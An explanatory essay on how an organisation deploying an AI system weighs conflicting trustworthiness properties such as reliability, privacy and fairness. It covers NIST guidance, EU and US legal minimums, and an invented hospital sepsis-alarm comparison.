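# How deployers rank conflicting trustworthiness properties for a specific AI application

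## The properties, how they conflict, and what a deployer can choose

Trustworthiness properties are the qualities that justify relying on an AI system, such as reliability, safety, privacy, explainability and fairness. An organisation that wants to use AI often cannot get a high level of all of them. The most accurate system may be one that nobody on the staff can understand, and a system that protects the privacy of the people in its training data may perform poorly for small groups. The organisation then has to decide which properties matter more for its application, and how much of one it would give up for another.

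The deployer is the organisation that uses an AI system in its own work, whether it bought the system or built it. The provider develops and supplies the system, and is called a vendor when it sells to the deployer. A bank that trains its own fraud detector is both deployer and provider. A clinic that buys a program for reading X-rays is only a deployer, and it cannot control the training process, where many of the conflicts start.

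### The five properties

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* in January 2023. Its chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI: validity and reliability; safety; security and resilience; accountability and transparency; explainability and interpretability; privacy protection; and fairness, including the management of harmful bias. Five of these correspond to the properties named above. In NIST's scheme, accountability and transparency relate to all the others, and partly to how an organisation conducts itself. Security is relevant here where it affects privacy (keeping data confidential) or reliability (holding up under attack).

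Reliability means that a system performs as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. Accuracy (how close results are to the true values) and robustness (the ability to keep performing when circumstances change) both contribute to it. NIST notes that these two can conflict, so a deployer can face a trade-off even within a single property.

Safety means that the system does not, under defined conditions, endanger human life, health, property or the environment. A reliable system can still be unsafe. For example, a dosing program may consistently meet its agreed error rate while the few errors it makes are all overdoses.

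Privacy, broadly, covers freedom from intrusion, limits on observation and people's control over information about themselves. Machine-learning researchers often use the word more narrowly, to refer to how much an outsider can learn about individuals from a model or its outputs. Sanderson, Douglas and Lu (2023), in *Implementing Responsible AI*, distinguish this from the protection passwords give, because the information leaks through the model itself.

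Explainability concerns how a system arrives at its outputs. NIST distinguishes it from interpretability, which concerns what an output means to the person using it. For a deployer, both usually amount to whether the person who acts on an output can find out why the system gave it. A full mathematical account of a large neural network would not help that person much, because humans find such accounts very difficult to interpret, as Sanderson and colleagues observe.

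Fairness takes in equality, equity and the avoidance of harmful bias and discrimination. NIST warns that ideas of fairness differ between cultures and applications, and that a system with balanced predictions across groups may still shut out people with disabilities. One simple measure is accuracy disparity, which Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, defines as the largest difference in accuracy between any two groups *a* and *b*:

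Δ = max [accuracy(*a*) − accuracy(*b*)]

If a system is right for 92% of men and 85% of women, the disparity is 7 percentage points. Fairness has other definitions, and several common ones cannot all hold at once.

### What NIST leaves open

NIST does not rank the characteristics, but it treats validity and reliability as a necessary condition of trustworthiness and holds that risks of serious injury or death call for the most urgent priority. Otherwise it tells organisations to balance the characteristics according to the context of use. For example, they may have to balance interpretability against privacy, accuracy against interpretability, or privacy against accuracy when privacy techniques reduce accuracy on sparse data. Analysis can show that a trade-off exists and how large it is, but NIST writes that such analyses "do not answer questions about how to navigate the tradeoff". The answer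 depends on the values at play, and organisations should reach it in a transparent and justifiable way.

This is a fair account of the limits of measurement, but it doesn't give the deployer a procedure. NIST gives some direction when it says that trustworthiness is no stronger than the weakest of its characteristics. If so, this is a reason to set minimum levels first and make trade-offs only above them, rather than use a simple average, in which excellent accuracy could make up for very poor privacy.

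NIST is revising the framework. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 instructed the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, according to an introductory note to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023). No revised version had appeared by late November 2026, so the 2023 text on trade-offs still applies. None of the three deletions directly concerns that text. The passage on fairness, which mentions equity, seems more likely to change. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page that the agency edited on 30 September 2026, still lists the framework under its old name. The page has that title because US agencies now use "super intelligence" for what they used to call artificial intelligence, as the OCC (2026), the US regulator of national banks, explains in its guidance for bank examiners.

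### How the conflicts arise

Cresswell reviewed every pairing of five properties (fairness, privacy, robustness, explainability, and a system's ability to report its own uncertainty). In every pair, Cresswell found documented cases where a technique for improving one property harms the other, nearly always in both directions. The review covers harms but not benefits, and considers about one technique per property. It makes a good case that conflicts are common, but a deployer cannot learn from it how large any conflict will be, because it gives very few figures, all from other people's experiments.

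Privacy and fairness collide through the way developers train private models. The standard protection is differential privacy, a guarantee that a training procedure *M* gives nearly the same results whether or not any one person's record is in the data. For two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ by one record, and for any set *S* of possible results,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ

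Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger protection. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, one person's record can raise the probability of any result by at most about 10.5%.

In ordinary training, each record changes the model's parameters in the direction that would reduce the error on that record, and a badly predicted record changes them more. Private training caps the size of each record's change and then adds random noise. According to Cresswell, the cap is the main source of the unfairness. Suppose the cap is 1, a typical record produces a change of size 0.5, and a record from a small, poorly predicted group produces a change of size 4. The cap reduces the second record's influence from eight times the first's to twice, so the model learns less from the people it already serves worst.

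Sanderson and colleagues describe the usual outcome as a minor loss of accuracy overall and a considerably greater one for under-represented groups. Neither they nor Cresswell quantifies the difference. A deployer who checks only overall accuracy can miss the greater loss, so accuracy has to be measured for each group. That requires records of age, sex or ethnicity, the kind of information privacy protection is meant to guard.

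Explanations can also conflict with privacy by helping with membership inference attacks, in which an outsider tries to work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. If a hospital had trained the model only on patients with HIV, a successful attack would reveal that the person has HIV. LIME, a common explanation method, explains a single output by fitting a simple linear model to the complex model's behaviour on similar inputs. It then reports the simple model's weights as the importance of each input. The complex model's behaviour around a case differs depending on whether that case was in the training data, and attackers can exploit the difference.

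Noise added for privacy also damages explanations, because it blurs the relation between inputs and outputs. Cresswell cites experiments by Saifullah and colleagues in which explanations deteriorated severely across many kinds of model and data. Cresswell gives no success rates for attacks with and without explanations, and the leakage measurements cited in the review have other causes. Song and colleagues tested six common defences against manipulated inputs, and all six made membership inference more successful. By Cresswell's account, Boenisch and colleagues found cases in which differentially private training raised the success rate of membership inference from 19% to 95%. That figure is puzzling, since differential privacy exists to prevent such attacks. Cresswell offers it as evidence that private training weakens robustness, so it may describe attacks with manipulated inputs instead.

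The trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is the most familiar of these conflicts and probably the least firm. People can read a short decision tree or a linear formula. A deep neural network may predict better because it combines more faint correlations than anyone could list. But Sanderson and colleagues point out that developers can vary a model's complexity to find a middle position. Developers can also keep the accurate model and explain it with a simplified copy. This preserves accuracy, but the explanation may not match what the original model does. A deployer has to test both the readable model and the complex one to find out whether the readable one is less accurate in a given application.

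Robustness conflicts with fairness mainly when it means resistance to attack. Developers build this resistance through adversarial training, in which they make the small changes to training inputs that most increase the model's error, then train the model on the changed inputs. This tends to reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs, and by more for some classes than others, so gaps between classes widen even when the training data contain similar numbers of each. Measures to improve fairness can also weaken robustness, because they may leave records closer to the model's decision boundary, where a smaller change to the input is enough to flip the decision.

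The reviews again report the direction of effects but not their size, and the direction depends on what robustness means. In text classifiers, robustness to swapped words, such as gendered words, can improve fairness. Sanderson and colleagues also report that training for robustness may raise accuracy when the training set is small, because it keeps the model from fitting chance patterns in the data, but is likely to lower accuracy when the set is large.

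### Conflicts that a better option removes

A conflict between two properties is removable if some obtainable system does better on one without doing worse on the other. A deployer can look for such conflicts before setting any priorities. An option is any system or configuration the deployer could choose, including using no AI. An option is dominated if another option is at least as good on every criterion of comparison and better on at least one.

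Suppose that system A is right in 90% of cases with a gap of 6 points between groups, B in 88% with a gap of 7, and C in 86% with a gap of 2. A dominates B because it is more accurate and has a smaller gap, so the deployer can drop B without deciding whether accuracy or fairness matters more. Accuracy and fairness conflict in the choice between A and C, since A is four points more accurate but C's gap is four points smaller.

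The options that survive this test form the Pareto frontier. Cresswell suggests that researchers could push the frontier outward by optimising for several properties at once, but leaves this to future work. A deployer's frontier contains only the options it can actually obtain, so properties that conflict in this year's tender may no longer conflict in the next. With five criteria and a handful of options, the test may not eliminate any, because an option survives if it is the best on even one criterion.

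Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers could ease many trade-offs by modelling causes. They restate each property as a requirement that a model's behaviour stay the same under some change. Fairness requires this when a protected attribute such as age changes, privacy when one person's data enter or leave the training set, and robustness when the surroundings change. Explainability requires that outputs stay the same under irrelevant changes and change predictably under relevant ones. Conflicts arise when developers enforce one requirement everywhere and so suppress information needed for another purpose. Uniform privacy noise, for instance, obscures patterns in small groups first, because few data support them. A developer who knows which variables cause which could block only the objectionable causal paths.

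The illustration uses synthetic data on whether patients return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. Age influences the prediction through laboratory results, through type of insurance, and directly. Only the laboratory route is legitimate, since insurance type is an unfair stand-in for age and the direct influence is also inadmissible. Each hospital's recording quirks also predict readmission without reflecting clinical risk. Adding noise to every variable reduced accuracy, and an attacker could still recover a patient's insurance type from the correlated variables. A fairness penalty that ignored causes weakened the laboratory route along with the insurance route, and accuracy dropped substantially. A model built on the causal graph (a diagram of which variable affects which) did best on fairness, privacy and explainability. A version with weaker causal knowledge and training data from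 several hospitals came second, but did better than the full causal model on a hospital absent from the training data.

The comparison favors the causal model. The fairness score was higher when predictions were less sensitive to insurance type, the privacy score was higher when insurance type was harder to guess, and the explainability score was the share of the prediction that came from causally justified variables. A model that leaves out insurance type and uses only justified variables will do well on all three almost by definition. Binkyte and colleagues attribute the result to design and present the simulation as a proof of concept. The simulation does make it plausible that blunt protections involve larger trade-offs than necessary. Applying the remedy is harder, since developers rarely have the full causal graph and a wrong graph would lead them to suppress the wrong signals.

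Some conflicts would remain even if the causal graph were correct. Stronger privacy often reduces usefulness, whatever the method. People may also agree that a characteristic affects an outcome but disagree about whether it is fair to use it in a decision. Causal analysis can show where they disagree, but the deployer still has to decide whether using it is fair.

### What a deployer can change

Only the provider can change a model's architecture, original training data and training objective. Differential privacy, adversarial training and most causal methods all require changes of this kind. Cresswell describes three stages at which a developer can reduce unfairness: before training, by balancing the data; during training, by adding a fairness term to the training objective; and after training, by using the model's scores differently for different groups. A deployer that buys a finished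 system can normally use only the last. For the other two, it can ask the vendor to make the changes, require them in the contract or buy from another vendor.

Fine-tuning is further training of a general model on the deployer's own examples. Where a provider permits it, the deployer can change some properties that the provider would otherwise set. However, fine-tuning a language model on one topic can undo the provider's guardrails.

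The largest decision left to a buyer is which system to choose, because that choice fixes everything determined in training. The buyer also controls the data it feeds into the system. Withholding details that identify people protects privacy but can lower accuracy. Accuracy also drifts as conditions change. Sanderson and colleagues note that a system may need periodic recalibration or retraining, but warn that updates without thorough testing can make it unstable.

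Thresholds are easier to change than the model itself because changing them requires no retraining. A threshold is the score at which a system raises an alarm or turns down an application. Lowering an alarm threshold catches more true cases but also produces more false alarms. A deployer can therefore treat one product with two possible thresholds as two options. Setting separate thresholds for different groups can narrow a gap in outcomes, but the deployer must record who belongs to which group, and the law may forbid separate thresholds.

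The deployer can also decide which outputs a person checks before they take effect. NIST suggests human intervention where a system cannot detect or correct its own errors. Such review can compensate for some unreliability, but it takes staff time and works only if the reviewers can recognise a wrong output. The deployer may therefore have to rank explainability higher than it otherwise would.

Deployers can also choose a system's scope of use. Sanderson and colleagues note that developers of medical AI may have to restrict a system to an ethnic group for which they have enough good data, since its outputs for others would probably be inaccurate. A deployer can impose the same restriction on its own use. This spares the excluded patients bad predictions but also denies them the tool. This loss of fairness will not show up in accuracy figures for the remaining patients.

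Scope includes what a system may do as well as whom it serves. The OCC bases its risk tiers more on consequences, the authority a bank gives the system and the degree of human oversight than on technical sophistication. A simple rule-based agent that can start transactions could present more risk than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts. The OCC offers its controls as illustrations and aims them chiefly at generative systems and agents, but the same reasoning applies to other systems. A deployer can often make a system safer by giving it less authority, without changing the model.

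Finally, the deployer can decide not to use AI. NIST holds everyone involved jointly responsible for determining whether AI is an appropriate or necessary tool for the purpose. The deployer should therefore include the existing way of working in the comparison and measure it the same way as the other options, because clerks and clinicians also make errors and may make more of them for some groups than for others.

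### The order of the decision

Cresswell advises practitioners to work with developers, users and the people the model will be used to assess to first rank the properties by importance. Practitioners then choose metrics, work out in advance how the properties might interact, estimate how likely and how severe each interaction is, test every property after each change, and use the initial ranking to settle compromises. This approach suits an organisation that is about to build a system.

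A deployer that compares finished systems has reason to measure before it sets exact priorities. How much weight privacy deserves depends on how much privacy is at stake between the options. If all of them protect it equally well, even someone who cares deeply about privacy can let accuracy decide. The drawback is that people who have seen the results may choose priorities to suit the system they already prefer. They should therefore see the range of results on each property, but not which system produced which. With that change, the steps are these:

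1. Describe the application: what the system will do, whom it affects, what happens when it is wrong, and whether the task needs AI at all.
2. Identify the legal duties and set floors, the minimum levels that an option must reach whatever its other merits.
3. List the options, including different configurations of one product and the use of no AI.
4. Choose a metric for each property, meaning the quantity that will stand for it in this application, and measure every option on each.
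5. Drop the options that miss a floor, and then the dominated ones.
6. Ask people for weights, which express how much they value the move from the worst to the best remaining level of one property compared with the same move on the others.
7. Combine the weights with the measurements into a ranking, and find out how far the weights would have to shift before a different option came first.
8. Write down the justification for the choice, with the evidence that the system is acceptably safe for its stated use and setting.
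9. Put the system to work within its limits, keep measuring, and reopen the ranking if the results no longer match those on which it rested.

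## Legal duties and minimum levels that come before weighing

Some requirements cannot be traded for gains in other properties. A US lender must give a rejected applicant the reasons for the refusal, however accurate its credit model is. An employer in the EU cannot justify software that reads workers' emotions from their faces by showing that productivity rose. Legislators have already decided these questions, and a deployer cannot reopen them. A deployer can also set minimum levels of its own, for example where one group would bear the losses and another would enjoy the gains. Both kinds of requirement come before weighing because they determine which options remain.

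### Three rules that limit exchange

Suppose a public office wants software to screen 1,000 applications for a benefit, 900 from a larger group and 100 from a smaller one. System D is right for 95% of the larger group and 75% of the smaller, so it gets 930 applications right. System E is right for 90% of the larger group and 88% of the smaller, so it gets 898 right.

A floor removes every option that falls short of a minimum level. If *x*ᵢ(*a*) is the level that option *a* reaches on property *i*, and *f*ᵢ is the floor, then *a* stays in the comparison only if

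*x*ᵢ(*a*) ≥ *f*ᵢ for every property *i* that has a floor.

A minimum of 80% accuracy in each group rules out system D, regardless of its 32 extra correct decisions. The office can still make trade-offs among systems that meet the minimum. For example, it could prefer a system with 84% accuracy in the smaller group to E if that system did enough better elsewhere.

A strict priority order compares options on the first property and uses the next only to break ties. Decision theorists call it lexicographic, because dictionaries order words by their letters in the same way. Option *a* comes before *b* if

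*x*₁(*a*) > *x*₁(*b*), or *x*₁(*a*) = *x*₁(*b*) and *x*₂(*a*) > *x*₂(*b*),

and so on down the list. If overall accuracy comes first, D wins by 93.0% to 89.8%. If accuracy in the worse-served group comes first, E wins by 88% to 75%. This rule forbids exchange at every level, not just below a minimum. A lead of a tenth of a point on the first property beats any advantage on all the others.

If the second property only breaks exact ties, it will almost never matter, because measured results seldom tie exactly. Treating small differences as ties gives it more influence but can make the ranking circular. Suppose that accuracy comes first, that differences of up to one point count as ties, and that the smaller gap between groups then wins. System F has 90.0% accuracy and a gap of 6 points, G has 89.2% and 4, and H has 88.4% and 2. G beats F and H beats G, both on the gap, but F beats H on accuracy.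 A deployer can avoid the circle by keeping only the systems within one point of the most accurate one, which sets a minimum accuracy that moves with the best option. F and G then remain, and G wins on the gap.

Sanderson, Schleiger and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI*, criticise the related habit of letting one dominant property settle a conflict. This takes little effort, but it gives the other properties no weight, and nobody properly examines the risks and benefits. The deployer may also have chosen the dominant property for reasons of cost or convenience. The criticism seems right when that property is an ordinary merit, such as a few points of accuracy. It has less force when a legal duty comes first, because the deployer then has nothing to weigh.

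The rule against options that violate a right is different again, because it is a yes-or-no test of what the deployer would do to someone. An option that falls below a minimum level can be reconsidered once the vendor improves it, but EU law bans emotion recognition at work, except for medical or safety uses, however accurate the system is. The rule against violating rights also limits the deployer's own conduct, so the deployer may not commit one violation to prevent two elsewhere.

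*Operationalizing Pluralist AI Governance with the Integrated Axiology–MCDA Framework* (2026) applies such a rule to dignity, justice, autonomy and privacy. It says deployers should exclude or reconsider options that violate minimum constraints on these values before weighing the rest. Each value must also have a weight above zero, so a property can have both a minimum and a weight. The paper draws on the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who holds that a just society must bring each central human capability up to a threshold. It is not entirely clear whether "reconsidered" means redesigning the option or relaxing the constraint, which would make the rule less strict.

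### The EU AI Act

The AI Act bans some practices, and most of its duties apply to high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and emergency triage. Annex I lists product laws, such as those on medical devices. An AI system is also high-risk if it is a product covered by these laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

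| Date | What starts for deployers |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on using AI to make intimate images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for Annex III systems, including the fundamental rights assessment |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems under Annex I |
| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

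In December 2026, the bans bind deployers but the high-risk duties do not. The new bans apply to a deployer only if it uses a system for the purpose of making the forbidden material, and they prohibit that use outright.

A high-risk system whose type and model reached the EU market before the relevant date is exempt from the duties until its design changes significantly, unless it is intended for public authorities. Two products in the same private tender in 2028 may therefore have to meet different legal minimums, with fewer for the older one. A deployer that wants to compare them on equal terms has to set its own minimum levels.

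The European Commission's *Article 26* contains deployers' main duties. Under the strictest, a deployer must suspend a system, whatever its benefits, and inform the provider and the authorities if the deployer has reason to think that normal use may put people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk. A public authority may not use a high-risk system that it finds missing from the EU's database.

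Other duties leave more to judgement. A deployer that controls the input data must ensure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative, which protects reliability and fairness, but it has to decide what is sufficient. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but can organise their work as it likes. It must keep logs for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. It must tell people when an Annex III system makes or helps to make decisions about them, but this does little for explainability because it does not tell them why a decision was made. Deployers must already support their staff's knowledge of AI, but the amended text does not require any particular level.

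None of these provisions sets a numerical threshold for the deployer, such as a minimum accuracy or a maximum gap between groups. Technical standards might eventually help, but by October 2026 only one harmonised standard for high-risk AI had appeared, on providers' quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that month.

Some deployers must also assess an AI system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. Under the European Commission's *Article 27*, this duty applies to public bodies and private suppliers of public services that use Annex III systems, except those for critical infrastructure. It also applies to any deployer that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices for their life or health insurance. The European Commission's *Recital 96* lists healthcare, education and housing among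 the fields in which a private company may supply a public service. The duty does not cover a diagnostic program that is high-risk only because it is a medical device, even if a public hospital uses it.

The assessment must describe the process in which the deployer will use the system, how long and how often it will use it, which groups it will probably affect, the specific risks of harm to them, the human oversight, and what the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including how it will handle complaints. The deployer then notifies the market surveillance authority of the results. The assessment covers fairness, privacy and safety together, since all three involve fundamental rights. Article 27 requires the deployer to assess the risks before using the system, but sets no level of risk at which it must stop. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for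 the fundamental rights impact assessment* announced a draft questionnaire for the assessment, published on 16 November 2026 and open for comments until 15 January 2027.

The Omnibus also addresses one conflict between privacy and fairness, making privacy the default and letting fairness override it only under certain conditions. Testing for bias may require records of ethnicity or health, which, unlike age and sex, belong to the special categories of data that EU law protects most strongly. Deployers may now process such data to detect and correct bias, but only where strictly necessary and where other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. They must restrict access to the data, share them with nobody, delete them once the bias is corrected, and record why they needed them. The provision does not require deployers to do this testing.

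### Data protection law

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016), or GDPR, applies to any deployer that decides why and how to process personal data. If the processing is likely to result in a high risk to people's rights and freedoms, the deployer must first carry out a data protection impact assessment. In the UK's version of the law, *Data protection impact assessment and prior consultation* requires the deployer to describe the processing, assess whether it is necessary and proportionate to its purpose, assess the risks to people, and set out measures to address them. If a high risk would remain despite those measures, the deployer must consult the data protection authority before processing starts.

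The assessment mainly protects privacy, though the risks it covers include discrimination. A deployer that meets the threshold must carry it out but has much freedom in choosing the measures. The law itself also involves a kind of weighing, because deciding whether an intrusion is proportionate requires comparing it with what it achieves. Part of the legal minimum therefore depends on the application and on judgement.

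Data minimisation works in a similar way. Personal data must be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for the purpose. GRC World Forums, a trade publisher, notes in a summary of UK guidance that what this means depends on the case. If two systems serve the purpose equally well, the deployer should prefer the one that needs less personal data. The choice is harder when the extra data make the system slightly more accurate. Suppose one system reaches 90.0% accuracy with 20 facts about each person and another reaches 90.2% with 60. If the purpose is "the most accurate prediction possible", almost any additional fact becomes necessary. If the purpose is a prediction that is right at least 90% of the time, the extra 40 facts are unnecessary. The deployer therefore keeps considerable freedom but has to use it when defining the purpose, and stating a required level of performance makes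 the rule much easier to apply.

The EU may change the GDPR. On 21 October 2026, the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the Council wants to keep the current definition of personal data. The Council must still negotiate with the Parliament, so the existing duties stand for now.

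### US duties on lenders and federal agencies

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, protect explainability for rejected credit applicants. A lender must generally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses credit, it must either give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant about the right to ask for them. Stating only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet internal standards is not enough.

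This duty is a minimum requirement, since no gain in accuracy excuses a missing reason. A complex model can meet it if the lender can identify the model's real reasons. The official commentary on the rule accepts more than one method of identifying the principal reasons from a credit score. One method compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, and reports the factors with the largest shortfalls. The lender must name factors that the system actually scored, but need not explain how they counted against the applicant. Plausible reasons from a simplified copy of the model do not meet the requirement if they differ from the model's own.

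Federal agencies have a separate set of minimum practices for high-impact AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees agencies on the president's behalf, issued them in its memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025. Agencies had a year to introduce testing before deployment, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, staff training, human oversight, a way for people to appeal, and consultation with users and the public.

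Testing, monitoring and oversight protect reliability and safety. The impact assessment also covers privacy and civil rights, and appeals give people some protection against errors that testing misses. Under the memorandum, each agency decides what test results are good enough, but it must stop using a high-impact system that does not comply. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular use only after finding in writing that following the practice would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The first ground covers cases where a minimum requirement could harm the people it is meant to protect.

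### The UK regulator's advice on trade-offs

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, has given deployers more direct advice on conflicts than most authorities. In 2019 two of its staff, Binns and Gallo, described the trade-offs that organisations face when they design or buy AI. In one example, a lender removes postcodes from a credit model because they can stand in for race. This may make the model less accurate, because postcodes may also carry legitimate information about job security. If a system is unfair because it has too little data on a minority, collecting more can improve both accuracy and fairness but reduce that minority's privacy.

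Covington's *ICO publishes blog post on AI and trade-offs between data protection principles* (2019) summarises the ICO's recommended steps. An organisation should identify and assess its trade-offs, look for technical ways to reduce them, and set clear criteria and responsibilities for decisions, with independent approval. It should then explain the trade-offs to the people concerned or to the staff who review outputs, and keep the trade-offs under review. Looking for technical ways to reduce trade-offs matches the search for dominated options.

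The ICO says in *What are the accountability and governance implications of AI?* that zero tolerance of risks to people's rights is unrealistic and not required by law. In *Annex A*, it nevertheless advises organisations to keep meeting their legal obligations while balancing competing interests, and to document their decisions. In effect, legal obligations set a minimum that organisations must meet before weighing other interests, although the ICO gives no numbers and no method for setting weights.

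The ICO has revised its guidance since 2019. Its *Guidance on AI and data protection* (16 March 2023) added a chapter on fairness that covers its inherent trade-offs and the use of personal data to reduce bias. The ICO put the guidance under review after Parliament passed the Data (Use and Access) Act in June 2025. In *The UK ICO's AI data strategy*, Lamba describes closer scrutiny of businesses and mentions new guidance and codes of practice. A UK deployer should therefore treat the 2019 steps as sensible practice and check the legal details against the current text.

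### Six conditions for overriding a principle

Law leaves many conflicts open, and medical ethics offers a test for them. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress developed an approach based on four principles: respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice. When two principles conflict, an override has to meet six conditions. Sanderson and colleagues apply the same conditions to conflicts between the properties of AI systems:

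1. The deployer can give a stronger justification for the property it favours than for the one it overrides.
2. The override has a realistic chance of achieving its purpose.
3. No morally preferable alternative exists.
4. The override infringes the other property as little as the purpose allows.
5. The deployer minimises the negative effects.
6. The deployer treats everyone affected impartially.

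The paper's example of a bank that identifies customers by voice shows how demanding these conditions are. Adding face images would raise accuracy by 10% but intrude further on privacy. Preventing theft might be a strong enough justification, but the bank would need evidence that better recognition reduces theft. It would also have to consider alternatives such as a physical security key. If a key worked as well, the third condition would rule out face images. Otherwise, the bank could request a face image only for large transfers, store encrypted templates instead of photographs, and check that the system recognises customers from different groups equally well. Conditions 3 to 5 closely resemble the EU's rules on using sensitive data to test for bias.

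The conditions rule out some compromises but do not rank the rest. The first is the hardest to apply because it requires a stronger justification without defining one. Sanderson and colleagues note that developers may base this justification on proportionality, the greatest total benefit, or the greatest benefit to the worst-off, and so may resolve the same conflict differently. For the benefit office, the greatest total benefit favours D, with 930 correct decisions against 898, while concern for the worst-off favours E. Sanderson and colleagues also doubt that the approach transfers easily from medicine, because AI development lacks medicine's common goals, long professional history and ways of holding practitioners to account. The conditions are probably most useful as questions that a deployer must answer in writing, because outsiders can easily spot a weak answer to the third or fourth.

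### Whether floors are irrational

Economists and decision analysts have long objected that a floor gives infinite value to the last unit needed to reach it and none to any unit above it. Suppose that D improves slightly and now gets 79 of the 100 applicants in the smaller group right. It gets 934 applications right in all, 36 more than E, but the 80% floor still excludes it. One more correct decision in that group would return D to the comparison, and it might well win. It is hard to believe that this one decision matters more than the 36 by which D already leads.

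The complaint about units above the floor applies only if the floor is the whole rule. A deployer that also weights accuracy in the smaller group will still value an improvement from 80% to 88%. The complaint about the last unit below the floor is correct, and measurement error makes the problem worse. In a test on 100 people, a system whose true accuracy is exactly 80% would score below 80% about 44% of the time. The deployer can reduce this problem, but not eliminate it, by testing on more people or by asking the vendor for an improvement after a narrow miss before rejecting the system.

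Floors can also rule out every option. If the office's clerks are right for only 72% of the smaller group, a floor that applied only to software would keep the clerks and exclude a system that made fewer errors but still fell below it, so the floor has to apply to the clerks too. If nothing passes, the deployer must find a better option or lower the floor openly and give its reasons, much as the US federal waiver requires.

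The best reply to the complaint is that the gains and losses fall on different people. In the original case, a move from E to D produces 45 more correct decisions in the larger group and 13 fewer in the smaller, a net gain of 32. But nobody compensates the 13 people who lose out, whereas a patient who accepts a painful treatment for the sake of later health gets the benefit as well as the pain. The floor can limit how much the office may let one group lose for another's gain, and this need not imply that the last correct decision has infinite value.

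This reply works well for floors on safety, privacy and accuracy within each group, where the people who lose are often not the people who gain. It does little for a floor on overall accuracy, because an average can rise while the smaller group does worse. It is also weak where the same people gain and lose. Patients might willingly share more data in return for a better diagnosis, for example, and a privacy floor would deny them that choice. Nor does the reply establish where a floor should be. If a loss to one person would prevent serious harm to thousands, most people would doubt a floor that ruled it out. A deployer has the strongest case for a few floors against serious harms, each with a justification that doesn't depend on which products are for sale.

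## Measuring each property for the application

A minimum of 80% accuracy in each group means little until the deployer decides what counts as a correct answer, which groups to compare and whose cases to test. The weights given to each property depend on the same decisions, because people cannot judge how much an improvement in reliability matters without knowing which metric is used for it. According to NIST's *Measure*, the testing section of the agency's playbook, what to measure depends on the purpose, audience and needs of the evaluation. Two deployers of the same product may therefore need different metrics for the same property.

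### From a property to a number

A hypothetical hospital is comparing four products, A to D, that warn staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly.

Overall accuracy would be a poor metric for reliability. If 2 in 100 patients develop sepsis, a tool that never raises an alarm is right 98% of the time. The share of sepsis cases caught is a better metric, but it depends on the alarm threshold, and staff can respond to only a limited number of alarms. The hospital therefore sets each tool's threshold so that all four produce the same number of alarms, then compares the share of cases they catch. Steinle (2025) points out in *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores* that even a perfectly accurate alarm is useless after a certain time, so the hospital counts a case as caught only if the alarm comes early enough to change the treatment.

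The hospital measures fairness by the gap in that share between two groups of patients. It measures privacy by counting the identifiable data fields, such as date of birth, that each tool sends to the vendor. To measure explainability, it shows clinicians a mix of right and wrong alerts with the tool's explanations and records how many of the wrong ones they spot. To measure safety, it deliberately creates faults, such as cutting off the laboratory results, and counts how many pass without a warning to staff.

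| Invented hospital example | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability: sepsis cases caught at a fixed number of alerts | 90% | 86% | 80% | 93% |
| Fairness: gap in that rate between patient groups | 8 points | 3 points | 4 points | 5 points |
| Privacy: identifiable data fields sent to the vendor | 30 | 12 | 0 | 20 |
| Explainability: wrong alerts that clinicians spot when shown the explanation | 50% | 62% | 80% | 55% |
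| Safety: faults that pass without a warning | 0.5% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 4% |

As its safety floor, the hospital allows no more than 1% of faults to pass without a warning. This rules out D, although D catches the most cases. D also beats A on the other four criteria, so a hospital that had not measured silent faults would have dropped A as a dominated option and might have bought D. None of the three remaining tools dominates another. A real hospital would also measure its current practice, which the example omits to keep the arithmetic short.

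### How the metric affects the ranking

A is the worst of the three remaining tools by the hospital's fairness metric, with a gap of 8 points between the two groups. If the groups have equal numbers of sepsis cases, A catches 94% of cases in one group and 86% in the other, B catches 87.5% and 84.5%, and C catches 82% and 78%. If the hospital had instead measured fairness by the share of cases caught in the worse-served group, A would rank best and C worst.

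Both metrics are defensible. The gap measures whether the hospital serves one group less well than the other, but a tool can narrow it by catching fewer cases in the better-served group, which helps nobody. The rate in the worse-served group avoids this problem, but it rises whenever the tool improves for everyone, so it overlaps with reliability. Someone has to decide which matters more, as Amsterdam did when it chose a fairness metric for a model that screened welfare applications. That decision can change the ranking as much as a change in weights would, but it can look like a technical detail, so the hospital may leave it to its analysts.

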